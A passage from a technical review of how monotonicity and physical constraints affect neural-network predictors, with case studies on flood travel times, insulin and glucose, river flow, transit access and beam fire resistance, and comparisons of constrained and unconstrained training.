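|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4 | 1 |
| Heavy traffic | 2 | 3 |

A search that varies one input at a time raises the 2 to 4, because the prediction for lighter traffic at the same depth is 4. It leaves the 3 unchanged, because the two cells next to it contain only 1 and 2. In heavy traffic, the corrected trip time then falls from 4 minutes to 3 as the water deepens. A joint search also compares the 3 with the 4 in the opposite corner, and returns 4 in every cell.

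The envelope works with any ReLU network that the solver can handle, but it requires a solver call for every prediction. If each call takes two seconds, predictions for the 48,844 wet road links in the simulated storm would take about 27 hours on a single machine. A network that is monotone by construction needs only a forward pass for each prediction.

### Other kinds of network, and networks built for verification

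Several designs from 2026 extend the guarantee to other architectures. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies an adjustable curve instead of multiplying by a single weight. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use exponentials to make every curve rise, so the network stays monotone during ordinary training. An earlier version was guaranteed to be monotone only for some parameter values, so training had to project the parameters back to those values. Krasnov and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on how the network groups similar inputs, a monotone version needs at most twice as many internal features as an unrestricted one.

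Tan's own design handles a sequence of readings, such as the depth on a road over the past few hours. Its memory holds the highest value so far and an average that gives recent readings more weight. Raising any past reading can't lower either number, and the prediction never falls when they rise. This restriction makes some patterns hard to represent. For example, the design did not fully reproduce the longest unbroken run above a threshold, which would show how long a road had been continuously flooded. Tan fixed this by adding the run length as a separate monotone quantity.

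Fingerhut and colleagues train their difference of two monotone networks, Φ₊ − Φ₋, so that its guaranteed output limits are narrow. The lower limit is Φ₊ at the bottom corner of the input range minus Φ₋ at the top corner, and the upper limit swaps the corners. How tight these limits are depends on how the network divides its work between the two parts. They illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2:

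| Φ₊(x) | Φ₋(x) | Guaranteed output range |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2·max(x − 1, 0) | −2 to 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | −1 to 1 |

Both rows describe the same function, but the second gives a range half as wide. Training therefore adds the width of the guaranteed range, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the prediction error. The width can't be less than the sum of the function's rises and falls, which is 2 here, so the second row is the best this method can do, even though the true range is 0 to 1. In the reported tests, training brought the width to within 0.5% of this minimum.

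A designer could add the depth rule to such a network by feeding depth only to Φ₊ and the other inputs to both parts. The prediction could then only rise with depth, but could rise or fall with the other inputs.

### Bounds and conserved totals

A fixed formula at the end of the network can enforce some physical plausibility constraints without changing the hidden layers. This works for bounds, orderings among outputs and conserved totals because each involves only the outputs of a single query. In the table, each z is an unrestricted number from the last hidden layer.

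| Constraint | Output formula |
|---|---|
| Inflation is never below 1 | 1 + eᶻ |
| Output stays between l and u | l + (u − l)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) |
| Lake density never falls from one level to the next | density at the level above + eᶻ |
| Volumes in all areas add up to V | V · e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all areas) |

You and colleagues use a similar restriction inside their networks, where the values of each calibrator must stay between 0 and 1.

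Bounds combine easily with monotonicity. The first two formulas rise with z, so if z obeys the depth rule, the bounded output does too. Inflation also has to equal exactly 1 on a dry road, which 1 + eᶻ can only approach. If h is any network that is monotone in depth, the formula

1 + h(x, d) − h(x, 0)

gives 1 at zero depth, never drops below 1, and never falls as the water rises. It costs one extra evaluation of h.

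Conserving a total takes more care. The formula in the last row divides a known volume V into shares, so the volumes are never negative and always add up to V. If V is wrong because nobody measured the water lost to drains, the predicted volumes will add up to the wrong total. Another option is to predict only the flows between areas and calculate each new volume as the old volume plus inflow minus outflow. If both areas use the same value for the flow between them, the total is conserved, but an area can end up with a negative volume if its predicted outflow is too large.

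A conserved total can also interfere with a monotonicity rule. Suppose heavier rain raises V from 100 to 110 units and also raises every zᵢ. If the other areas' zᵢ rise more, one area's share might drop from 50% to 40%, and its predicted volume would fall from 50 to 44 units. This would break a rule that more rain never reduces the water in that area, even though the total is exact and every zᵢ rose with the rain.

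## Accurate networks that respond in the wrong direction

In controlled tests, researchers in several fields changed one input to networks that predicted held-out data well, then compared the response with the one they expected. Many of the networks responded in the wrong direction. None of them predicted travel times on flooded roads, but a travel-time network could fail in the same ways. How much a failure proves depends on what else changed with the input, how well founded the expected response was, and whether such inputs would occur in use.

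### Bus stops without a bus

The newest of these tests, from November 2026, concerns surrogates that estimate how a proposed bus system would change people's access to 105 categories of destination. Zacher and Lienkamp measured accuracy on 818 map squares from two German regions that they had kept out of training. They expressed it as

skill = (2.997 − e) / (2.997 − 1.069),

where e is the average error. A predictor that always answers "no change" has an error of 2.997, and so a skill of 0. The surrogates work with a compressed version of the 105 categories. Compressing the correct answers and restoring them already causes an error of 1.069, which corresponds to a skill of 1.

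One design, which processes the bus system separately from the rail lines and destinations, reached a skill of 0.407. Zacher and Lienkamp then ran the disconnected-stop test on artificial scenes. They erased the bus route and left everything else unchanged, which should have eliminated the predicted benefit. The test was lenient, because a surrogate passed if the benefit fell below a third of its earlier value. This design passed in 0.2% of cases, so it almost always predicted at least a third of the original benefit for stops that no bus served.

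Zacher and Lienkamp then added training examples of disconnected stops, each with a correct answer of zero, and examples with a slightly rescaled bus input. The pass rate rose to 79% and the skill to 0.568. Because they added both kinds at once, this result doesn't show which one helped. They trained another design in steps, adding one kind of example at a time and keeping the earlier ones.

| Examples added at this step | Skill | Disconnected-stop test passed |
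|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.3% |
| Flipped and rotated maps | 0.272 | 0.1% |
| Rescaled bus input | 0.428 | 0.2% |
| Disconnected stops | 0.488 | 88% |
| Short stubs of route | 0.560 | 59% |

The disconnected stops clearly accounted for the improvement. The last step added stub examples to try to fix another fault. If only a stub of the route remains, too short to provide any service, the benefit should again vanish, but the surrogates passed this test in only 0.6% of cases before the stub examples and 0.7% after them. Perhaps they had learned to respond to any piece of line beside a stop, including a stub. The stub examples also undid part of the earlier repair, making the last surrogate worse at recognizing disconnected stops than the one before it. Yet its skill was the highest, so anyone choosing by skill alone would have picked it.

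Repeating the same training can also give a different result. In another test, Zacher and Lienkamp ran ten surrogates with the bus system at a quarter of its normal strength, which should cut the predicted benefit to less than a third. The surrogates were trained in the same way, apart from random choices such as the starting weights, but their pass rates ranged from 9% to 98.5% of cases. A test result therefore applies to only one trained network, and a retrained network needs to be tested again.

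These violations occur on inputs unlike real data. The scenes are artificial, although their layout follows statistics from real map squares, and no operator runs a stop without a route. The fault matters because the surrogates are meant to score candidate designs for a program that searches for the best one. The program could find that stops without routes score well and propose them, unless it is restricted to connected routes.

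### Testing the rule before blaming the network

Zacher and Lienkamp turned the artificial scenes into streets, timetables and destinations so they could check some of their rules against the slow routing calculation. Under one rule, moving a destination away from the bus route should remove most of the benefit that destination contributes. This held in all 3,998 cases with enough signal to judge. Two other rules also held in every such case.

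Doubling the number of stops along a corridor from 15 to 30 reduced access by 18% in the routing calculation, because buses spent longer standing at stops and through passengers lost time. The researchers had assumed a plausible rule, that more stops would improve access, but dropped it before the reported analysis. If they had kept it, they would have marked surrogates as faulty for correctly predicting the fall.

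A sound rule can also produce false alarms if the scoring is poor. In the first scoring method for the moved destination, a surrogate passed only if the total benefit before the move was more than 75% of the sum of the totals before and after. Suppose the destination contributes 10 units and everything else in the scene contributes another 10. A perfect surrogate predicts 20 before the move and 10 after it, so it fails with a score of 67%. Pass rates under this method were near zero. Zacher and Lienkamp corrected it by subtracting the background benefit, and average pass rates then ranged from 17% to 73%. These rates exclude roughly half of the cases or more, in which the surrogates predicted too little benefit to score.

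A tester could check the depth rule in the same way against a traffic simulation. But if the simulation slows traffic according to an assumed relationship with depth, the rule will hold for a single road because the designers built it in.

### More insulin, higher predicted glucose

The expected response is better established in blood glucose prediction: with everything else equal, more insulin lowers blood glucose further. Kushner and colleagues trained three networks to predict glucose an hour ahead for people with type 1 diabetes, using an average of 38 days of sensor and insulin pump records per person. The first was a standard network with two small layers. The second kept glucose and insulin separate in its first layer, to imitate how insulin accumulates in the body. The third had the same layout as the second, but with limits on the signs of its weights so that more insulin could never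 raise the prediction.

| Predictor | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Can more insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| Separate first layer | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| Separate first layer, limited signs | 46 | 61% | No |
| "Glucose will stay the same" | 56 | 58% | No |

Readers can't tell from the error column which networks break the rule. The prediction in the last row satisfies the rule only because it does not depend on insulin.

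One example for the second network starts from a real record of glucose readings over half an hour: 81, 79, 77, 76, 75, 72 and 43 mg/dL. Anything below 70 is dangerously low. With an insulin dose of 0.21 units 15 minutes before the last reading, the network predicted 181.4 mg/dL an hour later. With 0.31 units and the other 13 inputs unchanged, it predicted 207.7. An automatic insulin pump that used this network's predictions to try to raise the patient's glucose could give more insulin, which might cause a coma or death.

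The last drop in this example, 29 mg/dL in five minutes, exceeds the 25 that Kushner and colleagues treat as the reasonable limit, so the final reading may be a sensor error. But their analysis of recorded glucose histories, described earlier, found responses about as bad as those for invented ones, although the insulin doses still came from the solver, not the records. They also report the worst response, not the share of histories with a violation, so the result shows that violations occur near real data but not how often.

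Kushner and colleagues attribute the violations to people taking large doses of insulin just before meals. The meal raises glucose before the insulin has time to lower it, and the network receives the dose but not the meal, so it learns to associate insulin with a rise. They had removed records with a logged meal between the inputs and the predicted reading, but meal logs are often unreliable. Consistent with their explanation, violations were much smaller when glucose was high, when people often take a correcting dose without eating, than in the normal and low ranges. Low readings made up only 6% of the data, which may also have contributed. They did not retrain the networks with reliable meal records, which would have tested the explanation directly.

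If the explanation is right, the prediction may still be a reasonable forecast. Patients who take a larger dose are more likely to be about to eat, so their glucose may really be higher an hour later. The prediction misleads someone who uses it to choose a dose, because increasing the dose doesn't make the patient eat. A travel-time network that receives flood depth but not traffic could mislead a planner in the same way.

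### Rivers in a warmer year

For rivers, the expected response is less certain. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with two conventional models, which track water through simplified stores of snow, soil and groundwater. An LSTM processes a weather record step by step and carries information forward in an internal memory. This one was trained on data from 671 river basins across the United States and generally fitted measured flows better than the conventional models did.

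They ran two tests, one raising all rainfall by 10% with temperature unchanged, and the other raising all temperatures by 1 °C with rainfall unchanged. More rain should increase flow. In warm, low-lying basins with little snow, higher temperatures should reduce flow because more water evaporates. Neither rule holds at every moment. For example, a larger flood wave travels faster, so the river may already be falling on a day when it would otherwise have peaked. Flagging every day with the wrong sign would therefore produce false alarms even for a perfect model.

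All the models passed the rainfall test. In the warming test, the conventional models predicted less flow in low-lying rivers, apart from brief exceptions, while the LSTM often predicted more, especially during floods. The inputs were recorded weather made slightly warmer, so they were close to real data. However, the test covered only four low-lying basins, which Reichert and colleagues had chosen because every model fitted them well.

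They seriously considered that the LSTM might be right. It had been trained on hundreds of basins in different climates, so it might have learned how vegetation and soil adapt to warmth, which the conventional models leave out. To test this, they retrained it on different sets of basins. Training on the 515 basins below 1,000 m still gave mostly increases. Training on the 211 basins below 300 m mostly reversed the sign, in line with the conventional models. Removing inputs such as average rainfall and elevation did not solve the problem.

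All of these versions fitted the measured flows very well, but they can't all be right about warming, whatever one believes about evaporation. The result also shows that more training data can make a response worse. One possible reason is that warming increases flow for part of the year in snowy basins, because the snow melts earlier, and the LSTM may have carried some of that response over to basins without snow.

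### The right direction and the wrong size

A network can pass a test of direction and still respond badly. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, raised temperatures by 4 °C for rivers in the Great Lakes region and kept rainfall at its recorded values. Their models also take as input potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water the air could draw from the land if enough were available. It rises with temperature. The researchers calculated it with two formulas, one based almost entirely on temperature and the other on the energy available at the surface. The two agree closely for past weather, but under warming the temperature formula gives much larger increases, which earlier research had shown to be exaggerated.

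With the temperature formula, the three conventional models and the LSTM all predicted reductions in average flow of between 17% and 25% at the median site. With the energy formula, the conventional models predicted reductions of only 6% to 9%, while the LSTM still predicted 20%. In the training records, temperature and potential evapotranspiration rise and fall together. An LSTM can therefore predict well while relying on temperature and largely ignoring potential evapotranspiration, and this shows only in a scenario where the two inputs no longer change together.

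The LSTM was also the more accurate model. Its median score on rivers outside the training set, in later years, was 0.72 (1 is perfect), against 0.54 to 0.55 for conventional models with settings taken from nearby rivers. It would also have passed a monotonicity check, because it correctly predicted less water. Finding the fault required an expectation about the size of the change, which is harder to defend than one about its direction. Wi and Steinschneider based their expectation on the physics of evaporation and the agreement of three conventional models. For the lowest flows, those models' predictions differed even in the sign of the change, so there was no expected response to test against.

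They also tested networks with physical constraints. A version that only conserved total water responded much the same way to both formulas. When they also stopped evaporation from exceeding its potential, the network followed the conventional models closely under both formulas.

Their experiment also raises the question of which inputs to hold fixed. Besides daily weather, the networks receive a description of each river basin that includes its average temperature and aridity. In the main test, these descriptions kept their historical values, so the daily temperatures no longer matched the stated average. When Wi and Steinschneider updated the descriptions as well, the LSTM and its two constrained versions predicted more water at 15% to 40% of the sites, depending on the network and the formula. The updated inputs were consistent, but they may have gone beyond anything in the regional training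 data. The same problem arises with a travel-time network that takes both flood depth and recent rainfall, because raising only the depth describes a flood with no cause, while raising both changes two inputs at once.

Training on more basins has had mixed results. In 2022, Wi and Steinschneider found that an LSTM trained on 15 basins in California often predicted more annual flow under warming, while one trained on 531 basins across the country did so less often. When they tested the national network in 2024, its predictions remained stable after they updated the basin descriptions, but it still predicted a loss of about 25% of the flow in the Great Lakes region. These findings and the result of Reichert and colleagues suggest that the relevance of the added basins matters more than their number.

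### Accuracy as a guide to consistency

In *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, Yang and Chui (2021) tested whether more accurate models are more consistent. They trained various machine learning models to predict the size of floods in Germany, then checked whether changing the inputs changed the predictions as expected. For example, more rainfall should mean more runoff. To their surprise, a model's accuracy and its consistency were uncorrelated.

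The lack of correlation means only that, among these models, knowing the accuracy didn't help to predict the consistency, not that accurate models are usually inconsistent. Reichert and colleagues cite the finding and add that other cases may be less extreme. Later results support a weaker version of it. Kushner and colleagues' three glucose networks had already shown almost equal errors and very different responses. The transit surrogates gained skill at the step where they lost part of their ability to recognize disconnected stops, although skill and consistency had improved together one step earlier.

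An accuracy score measures how well a network predicts for the combinations of inputs in the records, but changing one input alone often creates combinations that the records seldom contain. A network can therefore score well and still predict poorly when, for example, a planner increases only the water depth to see what would happen.

### How common violations are

The tests so far show that violations exist, but most don't measure how much of the input range the violations cover. Alif and Afrin measured this in 2026 for unconstrained networks on six tasks. Most of their networks came from federated training, in which several organizations train one network without pooling their data. The second column gives the chance that the network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The other columns give the share of points at which the network broke at least one rule.

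| Task and number of rules | Ranking accuracy | Full input range | Trimmed range | Real test records | Full range, steep violations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data (2) | 0.88 | 12% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Income, census (3) | 0.91 | 26% | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Reoffending (4) | 0.73 | 87% | 85% | 61% | 46% |
| Credit rating (2) | 0.77 | 7% | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Heart disease (4) | 0.87 | 50% | 44% | 49% | 27% |
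| Income, ten US states (2) | 0.85 | 26% | 16% | 5% | 10% |

On the ten-state income task, as on the census task, violations were much rarer among real records than across the full range. The reoffending networks, like the heart-disease ones, broke rules at many real records. The reoffending and heart-disease tasks have four rules each, which gives a network more chances to break one, so their violation rates can't be compared fairly with those of the other two tasks. The rates are also unstable, and the rate on real reoffending records had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across repeated runs.

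Networks trained on pooled data broke the rules more than the federated networks did, on 49% of the full range for the census task and 64% for heart disease, so federated training was not the cause. On the census task, longer training raised the rate from 19% after two rounds to 34% after 40, although accuracy on test records had peaked after six.

The slopes behind these figures were calculated with every other input held fixed, but some of the rules are matters of judgment. Alif and Afrin left age unconstrained in the census task because income rises and then falls with age. They also left cholesterol unconstrained in the heart task because its effect differed between hospitals' records. They kept a rule that a higher maximum heart rate means lower risk, but noted that some sites might dispute it. On the real tasks, a few of the predictions that break a rule may therefore be correct.

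The invented data remove that doubt, because Alif and Afrin generated them from a formula that always rises with two of the inputs. The networks still broke the rule at 10% of test records. Alif and Afrin deliberately gave these two inputs weak effects compared with the others. In a preliminary run with the effects four times as strong, an unconstrained network learned a monotone function. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which small true rises are the easiest to reverse. Large errors can also reverse a rise, so a travel-time network might break the depth rule at depths that are rare in its training records.

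## Measured gains and costs of constrained training

As the previous section described, limiting the signs of the weights stopped Kushner and colleagues' glucose network from predicting higher glucose as insulin increased, without reducing its accuracy. Extra, targeted training examples made Zacher and Lienkamp's transit surrogates more accurate. To measure a constraint's effect, researchers train the same predictor with and without it and compare the error and the violations.

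Afolayan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict trip times, with a penalty that covered features such as road length and signal cycle length. They simulated traffic in four road networks, with 50 combinations of demand and signal timing in each, and tested the model on combinations it had not seen.

| Road network | Average error, no penalty (s) | Average error, penalty (s) | Violation score, no penalty | Violation score, penalty |
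|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt | 55.1 | 53.8 | 13.8 | 0.07 |
| Cologne | 21.0 | 21.1 | 11.9 | 0.03 |
| Monaco | 35.5 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 0.09 |
| Luxembourg | 68.6 | 66.9 | 22.1 | 0.03 |

The violation score fell by more than 99% on every network, while the average error changed by less than 3%. The score is the average size of the wrong-signed slopes, so the remaining violations could be rare and steep or common and shallow. The small gains in Ingolstadt and Luxembourg may be due to chance, because the results don't include the spread across repeated training runs.

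Afolayan and colleagues also used the penalised network to choose signal timings. Judged against the simulator, it correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt traffic in 82% of cases in Luxembourg and 79% in Ingolstadt. A planner would care more about this accuracy than about the average error, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment without the penalty, so we don't know whether the penalty improved it.

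### Accuracy gains that may be chance

Salim and colleagues report much larger gains in accuracy. They predicted the number of ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of census tracts in Chicago, using features such as job density, where an increase should never lower the prediction. For each combination of four networks and five features, they tried five penalty weights and reported the one with the lowest squared error on the test data. The penalised network's error was between 1% and 36% lower than the unpenalised network's in 19 of the 20 combinations and 2% higher in the other, although their text says every combination improved.

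Comparing the best of five penalised runs with one unpenalised run favours the penalty. If the penalty had no effect, the six runs for each combination would differ only by chance. One of the five penalised runs would then have the lowest error with probability 5/6, so we would expect an apparent improvement in about 17 of the 20 combinations.

The full results allow a fairer count, in which 56 of the 100 penalised runs had a lower squared error than the unpenalised run of the same network. These were 24 of 25 runs for the convolutional network, 18 of 25 for the deepest of the other networks, and 9 and 5 of 25 for the remaining two. Each network has only one unpenalised run, so if that run had an unusually high error by chance, nearly all of the network's penalised runs would look good.

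The results also depend on the error measure. For the convolutional network, the average absolute error was *higher* in 24 of the 25 penalised runs. Squared error gives more weight to large errors, so the penalty may have reduced a few of those while making typical predictions slightly worse. Salim and colleagues don't report monotonicity violations before and after adding the penalty, so it is unclear whether the networks became any more monotone.

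### Average error and flooded streets

For flood prediction, a constrained network can look worse on average yet find more of the flooded streets. *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* trained its networks on 300 samples from simulations of two storms in Norfolk, Virginia. One version penalized water that rises uphill or appears without a source. Another added a false-alarm penalty that is weaker in valleys, where streets tend to lie. The table gives averages over three random splits of the data. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

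| | No constraints | Physics penalties | Physics and terrain-aware false-alarm penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error (m) | 0.0086 | 0.0165 | 0.0125 |
| Flooded street pixels found | 44% | 77% | 39% |
| F1 score on street pixels | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

With physics penalties, the network found many more flooded streets but also raised many more false alarms. On one of the splits, for every 1,000 street pixels that were truly flooded, the unconstrained network found 545 and raised about 400 false alarms, while the network with physics penalties found 849 and raised about 2,400. That is between six and seven additional false alarms for each additional flooded pixel found. The penalties are worth using if missing a flooded street is at least seven times as bad as closing a dry one, but not if drivers start ignoring the closures.

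The paper presents the terrain-aware penalty as a way to combine low average error with plausible street-level predictions. This penalty improves on the uniform false-alarm penalty described at the start of this report, but the unconstrained network outperforms it in all three rows of the table.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in recall comes from physics. The network with physics penalties was trained with errors on wet pixels weighted ten times as heavily as errors on dry ones, and the unconstrained network was not. No network was trained with the extra weight but without the physics penalties. Extra weight on wet pixels tends to make a network predict water more often. With a weight of 100, the network found 98% of flooded street pixels by predicting water on 69% of the map, when only 9% was wet.

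The violation figures don't settle this either. The uphill-flow penalty fell to about one millionth in every constrained version, but the paper gives no value for the unconstrained one. The version with the uniform false-alarm penalty had the lowest value, but it missed most of the flooded streets, and a model that predicts no water gets no uphill-flow penalty.

### Separating the constraint from other changes

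Poudel and Kandel avoided this problem in *Physics-guided neural network with an asymmetric safety loss for fire resistance prediction* by testing each change separately. Their networks, trained on about 21,000 simulated fires, predict how many minutes an insulated, strengthened concrete beam will survive a fire. Six monotonicity rules apply, including that thicker insulation should never shorten the survival time and that a heavier load should never lengthen it.

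The study tested two changes to ordinary training. The first added physics penalties for breaking the six rules, two bounds, or the requirement that a beam loaded to its full capacity fails almost at once. The second used a loss that penalizes overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate could get an unsafe beam approved. The study ran training five times for each of the four combinations: neither change, each change alone, and both together.

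To count violations, they raised each of the six inputs in turn by a quarter of a standard deviation. A beam counted as a violation if any of these changes moved the prediction more than half a minute in the wrong direction. They also tested XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

| Predictor | R-squared | Typical error (min) | Overestimates | Violation rate |
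|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.870 | 27.1 | 49.1% | 67.7% |
| Physics penalties | 0.877 | 26.3 | 48.5% | 16.4% |
| Lopsided loss | 0.793 | 34.1 | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Both | 0.797 | 33.8 | 30.2% | 6.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.912 | 22.2 | – | 55.3% |

The physics penalties alone removed about three quarters of the violations without reducing accuracy. Adding the asymmetric loss gave the lowest violation rate, 6.6%, but made the network noticeably less accurate. XGBoost was the most accurate predictor, but its predictions violated a rule on more than half of the beams.

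The lopsided loss contains no monotonicity rule, but it nearly halved the violation rate. Poudel and Kandel suggest that pushing predictions down also flattens some wrong-signed slopes. If so, part of the fall in violations reflects a weaker response to the inputs rather than a more correct one. The violation rate can't be used to distinguish the two, because a network that ignores an input has no violations for that input.

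### Accuracy across 1,320 runs

The largest comparison, by Alif and Afrin, covers the six classification tasks from the previous section. They measure accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the ranking accuracy in the earlier table. Suppose two people who reoffended score 0.9 and 0.4, and two who did not score 0.5 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair someone who reoffended with someone who did not, and the person who reoffended scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

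Five methods were compared with unconstrained training on each task: three slope penalties, a penalty on random pairs of records, and a network that is monotone by construction. In 29 of the 30 comparisons, the AUC was equivalent to the unconstrained network's, meaning that the confidence interval for the difference lay between −0.01 and +0.01. The exception was the monotone-by-construction network on the credit-rating task, which has only 1,000 records. The interval there, from −0.014 to +0.012, was too wide to show whether the AUCs were equivalent.

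This result follows partly from how the penalty weights were chosen, because Alif and Afrin considered only weights that kept validation AUC within 0.005 of the unconstrained network's. Their results across the full range of weights are better evidence. As the weight on the slope penalties rose from 0.1 to 1,000 (or to 100 for the penalty that uses counterexamples), the average AUC on any task varied by at most 0.0045.

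AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if they all shift up or down by the same amount. On the reoffending task, the monotone network had the same AUC as the unconstrained one but flagged fewer people at the usual cut-off of 0.5, and its F1 score was lower (0.41 versus 0.51). Both F1 scores varied a lot between runs, and a different cut-off might have removed the difference. AUC would not be enough for travel times, where the predicted values matter as well as the ranking of roads.

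### Where to apply a penalty

At the selected weights, penalties on the training records cut violations on the heart-disease task from 50% of the full input range to 4.8%. Adding penalty points drawn at random from the full range reduced this to 0.6%, and adding counterexamples reduced it to 0.1%.

More penalty points might help wherever they are, so Alif and Afrin also tried adding the same number of real records instead of random points. These are the violation rates on the reoffending task with a penalty weight of 10:

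| Penalty points | Full input range | Real test records |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| Training records and more training records | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| Training records and random points | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Random points only | 1.2% | 31.9% |

Where the penalty is applied matters more than how many points it is applied to. Across all tasks at this weight, adding random points gave fewer violations over the full range than adding real records in 34 of 40 paired runs. But random points alone left many violations among real people's records. For a flood network, this suggests applying the penalty both at recorded conditions and at depths missing from the records.

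Even the best penalty did not guarantee monotonicity. In 51 certification attempts per method, the networks that were monotone by construction always passed and the others never did. A search found counterexamples to 63% of the rules under the strongest penalty, not much below the 78% with no constraint. A penalty can greatly shrink the region where violations occur and still leave most of the rules violated somewhere.

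The constraints increased training time moderately, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.6 with a penalty and 1.4 to 1.6 for the networks that are monotone by construction.

### Outside the training range

To test whether constraints help most where there are no data to learn from, Poudel and Kandel set aside the 5% of beams with the heaviest loads relative to their strength. On these beams, the physics penalties cut the violation rate from 56.5% to 8.6% but left R-squared almost unchanged (0.42 without them, 0.41 with them). A monotonicity rule fixes whether a curve rises or falls outside the data but does little to constrain its height. The worst overestimate averaged 154 minutes with the penalties, compared with 144 without them. Only the lopsided loss reduced it, to 88 minutes.

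XGBoost never violated the rule on relative load for these beams, but this is not a strength of the model. Decision trees learn their thresholds from the training data, so the prediction does not change with load beyond the heaviest load in training.

The flood network's results are more encouraging. After training on the 2017 storm, the unconstrained version found 28% of the flooded street pixels in the 2022 storm, while the version with physics penalties found 61%. Its F1 score was also higher, at 0.42 against 0.37. When the training and test storms were swapped, the penalties again raised recall, from 40% to 61%, but the F1 score fell from 0.40 to 0.31. Two storms are too few to show which outcome is typical, and the extra weight on wet pixels affects both results.

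### Why more data shrink the gain

A true constraint improves accuracy only when the network would otherwise have broken it, which happens less often with more data. Suppose a network must estimate a single slope whose true value is 1. With a small dataset, the estimate's error is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate is negative 16% of the time. Constraining the slope to be nonnegative, by replacing negative estimates with zero, lowers the expected squared error by 24%. Four times as much data halves the standard deviation and reduces the improvement to 4%. With sixteen times as much data, the improvement is less than 0.01%.

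The evidence from real networks weakly supports this. Poudel and Kandel had about 14,000 training records and saw no clear gain in accuracy. Alif and Afrin's largest gain from a slope penalty was 0.005 AUC, on the credit-rating task, which was one of their two smallest tasks. That gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The heart-disease task, which is slightly smaller, showed no gain.

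If the true slope is −1, an estimate constrained to be non-negative has a squared error of at least 1 however much data there are, while the error of an unconstrained estimate shrinks towards zero as data are added.

The random-pair penalty ignores differences in the other inputs, so it in effect enforces a false rule. At a weight of 10, it lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.26. It also made violations of the real rules more common on three of the six tasks. On the heart-disease task, violations rose from 50% to 87% of the input range.

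### True rules and biased data

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that requiring river models to conserve water might make them less accurate, because errors in measured rainfall and flow mean that the recorded totals don't balance. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this on about 530 river basins in the United States. It compared an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM that conserves water by construction, and a conventional model, using two rainfall datasets that disagree about how much rain fell. The table gives the median score across basins, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

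| Rainfall data | Ordinary LSTM | Water-conserving LSTM | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that conserving water appears to reduce skill overall, but the loss is tiny and within the margin of error of these medians. With Daymet, which probably overstates rainfall in the eastern states, the ordinary LSTM did better on a related score in 323 basins and the water-conserving one in 208. With NLDAS, the water-conserving network did better, by 282 basins to 249. This pattern is what one would expect from Beven's argument. But conservation explains very little of the gap between neural networks and conventional models, at most 0.01 of the 0.12 with Daymet.

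The constraint may have hurt performance so little because it was not completely strict. The water-conserving network can remove water that never reaches the river, to represent evaporation and other losses, so it can also remove rain that was recorded but never fell. It can't add rain that the records missed, however. If the records show 80 mm of rain and 90 mm of flow, the network can match the flow only by drawing on water stored earlier.

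Lower accuracy on biased records also does not always mean a worse network. In the earlier example of cars and lorries, the average recorded crossing time fell from 80 seconds to 60 as the water deepened, because the cars turned back. A network that obeys the depth rule must miss at least one of these averages by 10 seconds or more. It would score worse than an unconstrained network on test records with the same bias, but would give a better estimate of how deeper water affects a particular vehicle.

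### Rigid architectures

Alif and Afrin's monotone networks kept their accuracy, but when Afolayan and colleagues built a version of their trip-time network from monotone parts, its average error was 20% to 63% higher than the unconstrained network's.

Some of this loss came from replacing the usual network's recurrent unit, which reads the roads of a trip in driving order. The unit's internal gates can reverse the effect of an input, so the monotone version averages over the roads instead. The same substitution in the penalised network accounted for between a fifth and just over a third of the difference in error between the penalised and monotone versions.

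The monotone version also violated monotonicity. Its violation score was between 12.7 and 31.8, and in Ingolstadt it scored worse than the unconstrained network. A network that is monotone by construction would score zero, so some part of the design must have broken the guarantee. Afolayan and colleagues suspect the normalisation layers, among other things. Such layers can rescale values relative to one another, so raising one may lower the rest. The result is a good reason to check a supposedly monotone network before trusting it, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a properly monotone network would lose.

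### Constraining or correcting

None of these comparisons includes the obvious simple alternative of training an ordinary network and correcting its predictions afterward, for example with isotonic regression. Poudel and Kandel come closest, with a simple fix that alters the inputs instead of the outputs. They evaluated their networks on 50 real furnace tests, none of which lay entirely within the range of the training data. They then repeated the evaluation after clamping every input to that range, so that a steel strength above the training maximum, for example, became the maximum.

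| Predictor | Typical error, original inputs (min) | Typical error, clamped inputs (min) | Worst overestimate, clamped inputs (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 254.7 | 70.3 | 210 |
| Physics penalties | 286.1 | 61.5 | 145 |
| Physics penalties and lopsided loss | 122.3 | 56.7 | 32 |
| XGBoost | 50.2 | 50.2 | 61 |

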